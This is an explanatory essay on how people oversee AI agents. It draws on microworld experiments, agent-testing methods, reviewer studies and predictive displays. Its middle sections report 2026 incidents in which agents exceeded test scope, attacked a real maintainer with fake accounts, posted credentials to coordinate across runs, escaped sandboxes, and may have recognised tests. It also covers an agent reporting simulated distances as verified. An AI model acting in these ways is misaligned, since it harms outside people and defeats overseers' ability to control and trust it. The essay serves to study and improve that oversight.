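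*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's oversight rules are ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. The rules are written for systems with clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once in use, which does not describe an agent that adapts and acts through other systems. The article also finds that regulators who check only from time to time lack suitable tools for intervening in what agents do. Many agents, probably including a refund agent, do not count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, most companies will have to work out for themselves how to stop an agent safely.

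They should be equally careful about rollbacks. A team can restore last week's instructions in a minute, but since then the supplier may have replaced the model, and the agents may have added new cases to their memory. The old instructions would then run in a combination nobody has tested, much as Knight's old code did. The team can test a rollback on a copy of the system by stopping it partway through 20 claims, restoring the earlier version, restarting it, and counting how many customers get paid twice or not at all.

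## Learning how an opaque system works by testing it

A team can rehearse a rollback until it works every time and still not know why the agents failed. Many people know how to operate a complicated system but not how it works, and that may be enough while conditions stay the same. To learn how an opaque system works, people have to take some actions mainly to get information, and they tend to skip these when they have a target to meet.

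### The sugar factory

The best-known evidence comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In three experiments, they compared how well people controlled small simulated systems with how well the same people answered written questions about them afterwards. One system was a sugar factory. In each round the participant chooses how many workers to employ and tries to bring output to a target. The participant does not know the rule:

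output now = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

Workforce is measured in hundreds of people and output in thousands of tons. Both run from 1 to 12, and the program moves any result outside that range to the nearest limit. The noise shifts output up or down by one in about two-thirds of rounds.

Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Explaining the system improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked aloud while they worked. Talking aloud without the explanation had no effect. Some psychologists took such results as evidence of implicit learning, which means acquiring a skill without being able to put it into words.

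### Why a constant workforce doesn't settle the output

Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, the target is 9,000, and there is no noise. The obvious plan is to employ 900 workers and wait. Output then becomes 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, then 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, then 12 again, and so on forever. Each round turns a shortfall of three into an excess of three:

output now − workforce = −(previous output − workforce)

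The swing in output never shrinks, so a constant workforce gives a constant output only if the workforce and output figures were equal at the start. With noise, each random shift also carries over into later swings.

A better rule is to average the target and the previous output, in thousands of tons, and employ that many hundred people. With a target of 9,000 tons and a previous output of 6,000, this gives (9 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7.5, or 750 people. The participant can't employ 750, but 700 would produce 8,000 tons and 800 would produce 10,000, and the researchers counted both as on target. If the noise is equally likely to go up or down, a person using this rule would be on target in about 25 rounds out of 30, compared with about four for someone choosing at random.

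In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995), 38 students at the University of Bonn averaged 7.6 rounds on target in their first 30 and about 9 in their second 30, somewhat worse than Berry and Broadbent's participants. They had clearly learned something, but they were still off target about two-thirds of the time, so they are a weak example of skill without understanding.

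### What the participants could report

Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that good controllers might do badly on the questions because they have seen fewer of the answers. The questions cover the whole range, but a person who keeps output near 9,000 tons never sees what 300 workers produce after a round of 2,000 tons.

The Bonn results partly support this. In the second 30 rounds, students who were on target more often tended to have seen fewer different combinations of output and workforce (a correlation of −0.40). Students who had seen more combinations tended to answer more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about combinations they had seen and 39 percent of those about combinations they had not.

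The students could also report more than would be expected if their skill were purely implicit. They answered 5 of the 12 questions correctly on average. Guessing would have given about 3, because the researchers accepted answers that were off by one. Control performance and question scores were related in a subgroup of ten students, some of whom did well on both and others poorly on both.

These results do not contradict the more modest claim in Dienes and Berry (1997) that people can learn to hold a system at a target without being able to explain to others, in their own words, how to make the decisions. Picking an answer from a list is easier than writing instructions for a colleague.

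### What a supervisor who works by feel cannot do

Suppose one member of the refund team has learned, over a year, to adjust the agents' caution setting so that they pass about 50 claims a day to human approvers. If she leaves, her successor has to start again. Even a good explanation may not be enough, since in Berry and Broadbent's experiments an explanation improved participants' control only when they also talked through their own attempts. A handover should include some days in which the successor makes the adjustments and explains them aloud while the departing member listens.

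She also can't justify an intervention before its results are in. If she wants to raise the caution setting in the week before Christmas because of a feeling, her manager can't check that feeling and can only trust her record or refuse.

Her skill may also fail in a new situation. If she only remembers how to keep referrals near 50, she won't know which setting would bring them down to 20. In the sugar factory, a person who knows the rule can switch to a target of 3,000 tons by replacing one number. In a second experiment by Buchner and colleagues, 40 students received a new target every 20 rounds, while 39 others kept the same one. In the last 20 rounds, the students with changing targets were on target an average of 6.3 times, compared with 7.8 for the others.

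In that experiment, the students with changing targets also answered fewer questions correctly than the others, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. The researchers had expected them to answer more, because they had seen more combinations, 39.5 on average compared with 31.1. Varied experience is evidently not enough to teach people how a system works, at least when they are pursuing one target after another.

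### Changing one input, none, or several

A planned series of tests can reveal the same kind of rule within a few rounds. Suppose a coach wants to know how two kinds of training affect a player's exhaustion, and the hidden rule has this form:

exhaustion next = a × exhaustion now + b × training A + c × training B

The coach has to find a, b and c. The table shows one way to do so.

| Round | A | B | Exhaustion before | Exhaustion after | What the coach can work out |
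|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | Half remains |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Half remains again, so a = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 5 would have remained, so b = 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 6 would have remained, so c = −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 + 7 − 2 = 7, as the rule predicts |

The first two rounds are zero-input tests, in which the coach changes nothing and sees what the system does by itself. Without them, the coach would misjudge the effects of training in the next two rounds. Exhaustion rose by 2 in round 3, so training A would seem to add 2 when it adds 7. Exhaustion fell by 8 in round 4, so training B would seem to reduce it by 8 when it reduces it by only 2.

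A coach can sometimes change both inputs at once and still learn their separate effects, if another round changes only one of them. Suppose the coach already knows that half of the exhaustion remains. From one round with A and B both at 1, the coach learns that together they add 5. From a second round with A at 2 and B still at 1, the coach learns that they add 12. The difference, 7, must come from the extra unit of A. This works only because B stayed the same between the two rounds, so a coach who always raises A and B together cannot separate their effects.

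### Do people who test this way learn more?

Schools have tested this on a large scale with MicroDYN, a set of small simulations. In *Taking a Closer Look* (Stadler, Fischer and Greiff, 2019), 1,399 Finnish ninth-graders tried to find out how three kinds of training affected a simulated handball team, and drew the links they found.

| | Drew the correct links | Did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
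| Varied each input by itself at least once | 523 | 143 | 79% |
| Did not | 21 | 712 | 3% |

Stadler and colleagues also cite an analysis of a climate-control task from PISA 2012, the international school assessment, in which use of the same strategy was strongly related to overall performance for both individual pupils and countries.

Abler pupils may both choose the better strategy and draw better conclusions from it, so this comparison may exaggerate the strategy's own effect. The 143 pupils who tested the system well but still failed took as long as the successful ones and did about as much, so they were probably not careless. Molnár and Csapó (2018), in *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling*, studied 4,371 Hungarian pupils and likewise found that those whose strategy extracted all the necessary information did not always succeed.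 Pupils who varied one input at a time in a systematic order did best.

In their review of earlier work, Molnár and Csapó describe an experiment by Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) in which 36 undergraduates worked with a simulated biology laboratory. The students used the one-at-a-time strategy more as they went on. Those who used it more tended to do better, but even they generally did not work out the whole system.

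Good problem solvers also seem to make a habit of zero-input tests. *Exploring Multiple Goals Balancing in Complex Problem Solving Based on Log Data* describes an earlier MicroDYN study in which successful participants often observed the system without intervening, while unsuccessful ones tended either to do very little or to intervene constantly.

People can be less inclined to test a system when its subject is familiar. Molnár and Csapó report that in Beckmann and Goode's study of 80 psychology students, a familiar story led participants to assume many links between the variables and not check them. Supervisors of AI agents may be especially prone to this, because when an agent writes like a polite employee, it is easy to assume that it also makes decisions like one.

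All these tasks are easy compared with learning how an AI agent works, because they use small linear systems, which Dörner and Funke point out are stable and completely predictable.

### The effect of an early target

In the version of MicroDYN that *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* describes, participants explore a system and draw the links between its variables before they learn which values they must reach. Berry and Broadbent's participants had to control the factory from the first round, which may be one reason they gained little knowledge they could put into words.

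According to *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, people with narrow goals in a new environment learn less about its overall structure and are less likely to test it systematically. This may be because keeping track of the goal uses up attention, or because having a target changes what counts as a good move. For example, a sugar manager who employs 100 workers learns something about the factory's lower limit but is certain to miss the target that round.

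A general goal does not always work better than a specific one. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review, notes that some researchers have also found benefits from specific goals. Pretz and Zimmerman's *When the goal gets in the way* reports three experiments in which people predicted how a balance scale would tip. The effect of the goal depended on how hard the task was. A general goal helped some people discover the rule. Among those who never discovered it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems.

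A target may be the better choice when nobody is likely to work out the rule. For the refund team, the sensible compromise is to set aside time for testing before a new agent gets a target and again after each update, since the agent's responses may have changed without notice. A team that must cut the backlog by Friday will try whatever might cut it, and may finish the week with a smaller backlog but without knowing which change reduced it.

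### Testing an AI agent one element at a time

Suppose the refund agents' instructions contain the sentence "Be careful with expensive items", and the team suspects this sentence makes the agents refuse valid claims. The team can copy the instructions, delete only that sentence, and run both versions on the same old claims. If the team also shortens the instructions and adds two examples, it won't know which change caused a difference in refusals.

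Small differences in wording can change how a model responds. One study found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, or how readily it tells people what they want to hear. The study appears in *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of publications from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

An AI agent may also decide the same claim differently on different runs. The equivalent of a zero-input test is to run the unchanged instructions twice and compare the results. If the agent refuses 20 percent of valid claims, two batches of 20 runs will differ by at least two refusals more than half the time. A team that skipped this test could easily mistake a chance difference of ten percentage points for an improvement caused by its new wording.

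The number of runs a team needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to find. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20 to 60 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it needs about 23 runs of each version. For a rise from 20 to 30 percent, it needs about 290. Testing both versions on the same claims reduces the number somewhat, because differences between claims cancel out. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

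Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs when AISI tested it in July 2026. At that rate, ten independent runs would show no such action about one time in ten.

Such tests should run in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment where the agent's actions have no outside effect. For example, a sandboxed refund agent can go through the steps of paying a claim without moving any money. A simulation can also replace live trials, though its results are only as good as its model of the customers.

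### Interactions, memory and costly mistakes

One-at-a-time testing misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the refund agents refuse valid claims at these rates:

| | Polite message | Angry message |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt attached | 10% | 12% |
| No receipt | 15% | 45% |

A team that starts from polite messages with receipts and changes one thing at a time will find that anger raises the refusal rate by 2 percentage points and a missing receipt raises it by 5. It will expect a rate of 17 percent when both apply, but the real rate is 45 percent, which it can find only by testing the two together. Ten such features make 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations, so the team can't test everything and should begin with the pairs that are common among real claims or would do the most harm.

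Earlier tests can also affect later ones. In the sugar factory, output depends partly on the previous round's output, so the same 900 workers produce 12,000 tons in one round and 6,000 in the next. Someone who treated the rounds as separate tests would mistake this regular pattern for noise. Similarly, a refund agent that stores past cases may treat the hundredth test claim differently because of the first 99. The team should restore the same copy of the agent's memory before every run, unless it wants to study how the memory changes the agent.

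Agents can also pass information from one run to another. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent in the AISI test publicly posted its account credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later left written instructions for coordinating. When that happens, the 43 runs can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

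Some tests are too harmful to run on the live system. A refund team might reasonably try two greetings on real customers, but it shouldn't refuse valid claims to see who complains. A sandbox prevents that harm only if it is isolated from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth case. Before a team relies on a sandbox, it should try to send a harmless message from inside the sandbox to an outside address it controls.

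### When answers and actions disagree

In the July test, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It described the maintainer as a simulated character.

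In AISI's October report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used controlled tests to find out why. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue while another AI model simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules. They tested nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces, and ran 25 trials with each.

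With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued or prepared an attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 out of 25 trials.

A supervisor who had only asked the model questions would have concluded that the added facts had solved the problem. The explicit ban worked far better than the facts, though with 25 trials its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent. The result with the added facts resembles Berry and Broadbent's, in which an explanation improved people's answers but not their control of the system. The two results may have different causes, but in both, good answers were a poor guide to performance.

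Järviniemi and colleagues compared six other models in this way, and five of them also often continued attacks that the models themselves said would harm a real person. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A team that questions its agents should therefore vary the question as carefully as it varies the instructions.

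### AI systems that recognise tests

The sugar factory responds the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI agent may not. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model stopped short of doing so, they classified the reasons that appeared in its written reasoning.

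| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
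| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, look much safer than Mythos 5. But they also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising when they are being tested.

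Awareness of a test can also inflate the measured rate of attacks. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model may attack more often in a test it has classified as harmless than it would in real work, so the 32 percent could be too high. The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring, because the model mostly stopped when an attack looked difficult rather than wrong.

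Järviniemi and colleagues rightly recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Models can hold the same belief when the situation is real. Mythos 5 called a real person a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 percent for how often a model showed such beliefs during real work inside the company.

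All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges run with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and it relies heavily on the models' own reasoning, which may not be accurate. A refund agent has less reason to wonder whether its customers are real, but a claim from "Test Customer 1" for exactly $100 is easy to recognise as a test. Agents can also learn a lot from less obvious clues. AISI once placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, and the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its human operators despite the institute's countermeasures.

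The refund team can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past claims, with the personal details changed but the spelling mistakes and odd amounts left in. It should also compare test results with a checked sample of live decisions. If the agents wrongly refuse 5 percent of test claims but 12 percent of live ones, the team should first check whether the live claims are harder. If they are not, it should trust the live figure and look for whatever lets the agents recognise the tests.

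## What people catch and miss when they oversee AI agents

Comparing test claims with live ones helps only if the person checking a decision can tell when it is wrong. Experiments published in 2026 tested this by giving people an AI agent's work and recording which errors they found. In the most detailed experiment, nearly everyone checked something, but they often didn't check what mattered. People who missed an error were almost as confident as people who fixed one.

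### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

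The researchers prepared six silent defects, and each participant met two of them.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
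| Put members on a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Merge class tags regardless of capital letters | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required check, so lack of effort does not explain most of the misses. In 23 cases, however, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a specific requirement, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Five people then misread the evidence, and four recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

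Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it. They were no more likely to check, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said the results made them suspect that there might be a trap in the questions. Reviewers in an ordinary office have less reason to expect traps, so 51 percent may be too high an estimate for them. The 28 percent may be too low, since another participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks seemed unimportant.

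### Why confidence stayed flat

In 34 of the 43 cases where people handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.3) than when they had not (4.1). Seeing their mistakes between rounds barely lowered their confidence.

This is probably because people based their confidence on signs that looked the same whether or not the code had a silent defect. One participant assumed the solution was correct once the tests had passed, but the study was designed so that they passed either way. A manager therefore can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs a second look.

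Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings could not be used to rank reviewers against each other, because some people give higher ratings in general. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes might achieve little.

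### Records of what the agent did

Reviewers could also read the agent's record of its steps, but these records are long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for a better way to present such records. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that searches the web. In the first study, participants had the full record, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent had failed to find the price for a child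 and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, so the ranking is uncertain. The participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the steps but not the mistakes the agent made in carrying them out.

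In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the full record and four with a new display that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the record. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Full record | Record with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
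| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist made people faster and more confident, but they did not find more errors. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants could do the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between those with and without the checklist. It probably also mattered that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. A checklist filled in from an independent source might work better.

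### How an early error lasts

Suppose one refund agent misreads a tracking page and notes that a parcel came back too late. A second agent reads the note and refuses the claim, and a third writes to the customer about the deadline. The note, the refusal and the letter all rest on the same mistake, so a supervisor who compares them will find no inconsistency and could catch the error only by checking the tracking page.

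*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through a run, usually as a poor decision or an invented fact in a plan or a set of notes. In 74 runs, the agents kept and reused the error, often by passing it to another agent that acted on it.

In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 others, an agent mentioned the evidence but continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so they ran into the same problem again.

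These figures describe how failures unfold, not how often agents overlook their mistakes. An agent that noticed and corrected an error would usually have finished the task, so its run would not have been in the sample. A language model, Claude, did all the classification, and no person repeated it. For 88 of the runs, other researchers had already marked the decisive mistake by hand. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mark in 59 percent of those runs.

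Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agents' beliefs against the outside world | 43% |
| A rule for stopping agents that make no progress | 40% |
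| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages show where a control could have acted, not how many failures it would have prevented. They still suggest that a supervisor should spend less time on the final answer and more on the early plan and the sources of the facts in it. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agents would have repeated it.

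None of these runs involved payments or other changes to outside systems that a restore could not undo, although a refund desk routinely makes such changes.

### Warnings that staff saw at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed around late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

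In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated, cleared the message board, repaired the flaw by 6 July and believed it had solved the problem. Two days later, agents in a new set of tests began using another message board. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded.

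Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. By then the activity that METR studied had been over for about a week.

OpenAI staff had noticed each early sign, so the failure was mainly in judging the signs and checking that the repair had worked. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of them. Whether the decision of 27 June was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and the published accounts do not include that number.

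### Which microworld errors appear again

The user studies support some of the predictions from microworlds and contradict others.

| Error in microworlds | Result with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Giving orders without checking the results | Mostly absent in the coding study, though many checks were too general to find the defect |
| Retreating into a manageable detail | Present: people checked sums and screenshots and missed errors elsewhere |
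| Reacting mainly to the latest signal | Possibly present: people checked better straight after a visible failure |
| Learning little from feedback | Absent in the coding study, where people fixed more defects after seeing their results |
| Misjudging build-up, overcorrecting during delays, overlooking side effects, missing slow decline | Not tested |

The evidence that participants reacted to the most recent success or failure is weak. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but those 11 cases came from only six people. If the pattern is real, a single success was enough to make people relax, although one success is little evidence that the next piece of code is correct.

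The improvement after feedback is encouraging, but people in the coding study got unusually good feedback, learning within the hour which solutions had failed. The refund team waits six weeks for the bank's notices and may never hear from a customer who gives up.

The untested errors all need time to develop. In the coding study, each defect was present from the start, the agent did not change, and no backlog carried over from one task to the next. Participants spent about eight minutes on a task with a silent defect. At that pace, checking the 360 decisions needed to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent would take 48 hours, which is too long for a laboratory session. The best evidence on problems that develop slowly therefore still comes from microworlds and from the reliability-loss experiments with conventional automation.

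### The dispute over whether oversight can work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will reward agents for producing it.

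Passi and Singh make a related argument from fieldwork in a biology laboratory. They say a person must know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have some control over it before they can intervene, but companies tend to supply a stop button and neglect the rest. In one of their cases, an agent that had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies used one fly's speed for the whole group, and the answer happened to be close enough to pass. The fallacy in their title is the belief that adding a person is enough, and they want the companies that build and use agents to share the work of oversight.

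The journalist Timothy B. Lee is less worried in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an Understanding AI article written before the incidents of 2026. Companies already delegate work to people who make mistakes or have their own motives, and Lee thinks the methods they use to supervise those people will also work for agents. A company can give each agent only the access it needs, keep it in a sandbox, have an experienced person review its work, release changes to a few users first, and keep a way to reverse them.

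Both sides agree that approving every step does not work. Lee tried it with a coding agent, often did not understand the requests, and soon gave blanket permission for many of them. The two sides disagree about whether limits on access and a review of the finished work can replace close monitoring.

The coding study counts against relying on a single review. A second reviewer would help, but would help least with the defects that people miss most often. If two people miss defects independently, at least one of them would fix the ignored refunds 94 percent of the time, but the merged back-to-back classes only 16 percent of the time. Releasing the code to a few users first might expose both defects, since a member who never gets a refund will probably complain. A trial release would not help in the fruit fly case, because the answer looked right and nobody was harmed enough to object.

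The events of July 2026 also count against Lee's claim that a sandbox makes close monitoring unnecessary. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, and a configuration error gave Anthropic's agents internet access during tests that were supposed to have none. However, these were tests of hacking ability, and a refund agent that can access only the claims system is a much smaller risk. Limits on access remain the better first defence because they do not depend on anyone's attention, but somebody has to test them and watch for signs that they have failed.

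The claim that oversight erodes skill has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. In the coding study, frequent agent users did no worse than others, but a single session with 36 people could not reveal a gradual loss of skill. A proper test would require following the same reviewers for months and regularly asking them to do the work without an agent.

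### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can reverse an output or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard or override the system's decisions. These duties were postponed and will apply from December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws.

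Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this. The coding study offers some support for this objection. Its participants could inspect, test and change everything, and knew that the checks were incomplete, yet they left 61 percent of the silent defects in place. Overseers could therefore have every ability that Article 14 lists and still miss most of a system's errors.

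A company can measure how many errors its overseers catch by planting known ones, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The refund team could slip 20 wrong decisions into the month's reviews, make sure none reaches a customer, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only 8, they are probably missing many of the agents' real errors too. If the planted errors resemble the ones the agents make, the misses would also show which kinds of error the reviewers don't think to look for.

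## Displays that predict and simulations that answer what-if questions

Planted errors measure how well reviewers judge work that the agents have already finished. When a backlog is still growing, or a correction has not taken effect yet, the supervisor also needs to know what will happen next. A predictive display uses a model of the system to forecast this and shows the result.

### How a predictive display works

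Kelley invented the predictive display in 1958, according to Goillau (1978), in *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks*, a thesis on industrial process control. A program repeats four steps:

1. Read the system's current state.
2. Copy that state into a model that runs much faster than the real system.
3. Assume an action, usually that the operator leaves the controls where they are, and run the model forward.
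4. Draw the predicted path and return to step 1.

In Kelley's example, the model ran 500 times faster than the real system and restarted 50 times a second, so the operator always saw a prediction of the next 9.5 seconds.

Suppose a submarine is sinking 5 metres every ten seconds and should level out at 100 metres. With the controls set to full rise, it sinks one metre less in each ten-second step than in the step before, so it sinks another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 metres before it stops.

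| Depth now | Depth in 50 seconds if the controls stay as they are | Depth in 50 seconds with full rise from now |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 105 m | 90 m |
| 85 m | 110 m | 95 m |
| 90 m | 115 m | 100 m |
| 95 m | 120 m | 105 m |
| 100 m | 125 m | 110 m |

The operator has to act at 90 metres to level out at 100. Someone who waits for the depth gauge to reach 100 will overshoot by 10 metres, and a predictive display shows that overshoot while there is still time to prevent it. When Kelley tested such a display with a simulated high-speed submarine, operators could easily level out after a change of depth, which they found almost impossible without the display.

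The refund manager who lowered the approval threshold twice faced the same problem, with a six-week lag. After the first cut, a predictive display would have shown fraud staying at 60 cases a week until week 6 and then dropping to the target of 45. After the second cut, it would have shown a further drop to 30, and the manager could have reversed that cut the same day.

### Results with vehicles and process plants

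In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues had 12 students drive a real rover around obstacles with video delayed by three seconds, as it would be from the Moon. One predictive display drew a green outline on the delayed video where the rover should be now. Another cropped and stretched the delayed video to imitate the current view. The delay increased the typical completion time, and each display removed at least half of that increase. Neither helped the drivers keep a better distance from the obstacles.

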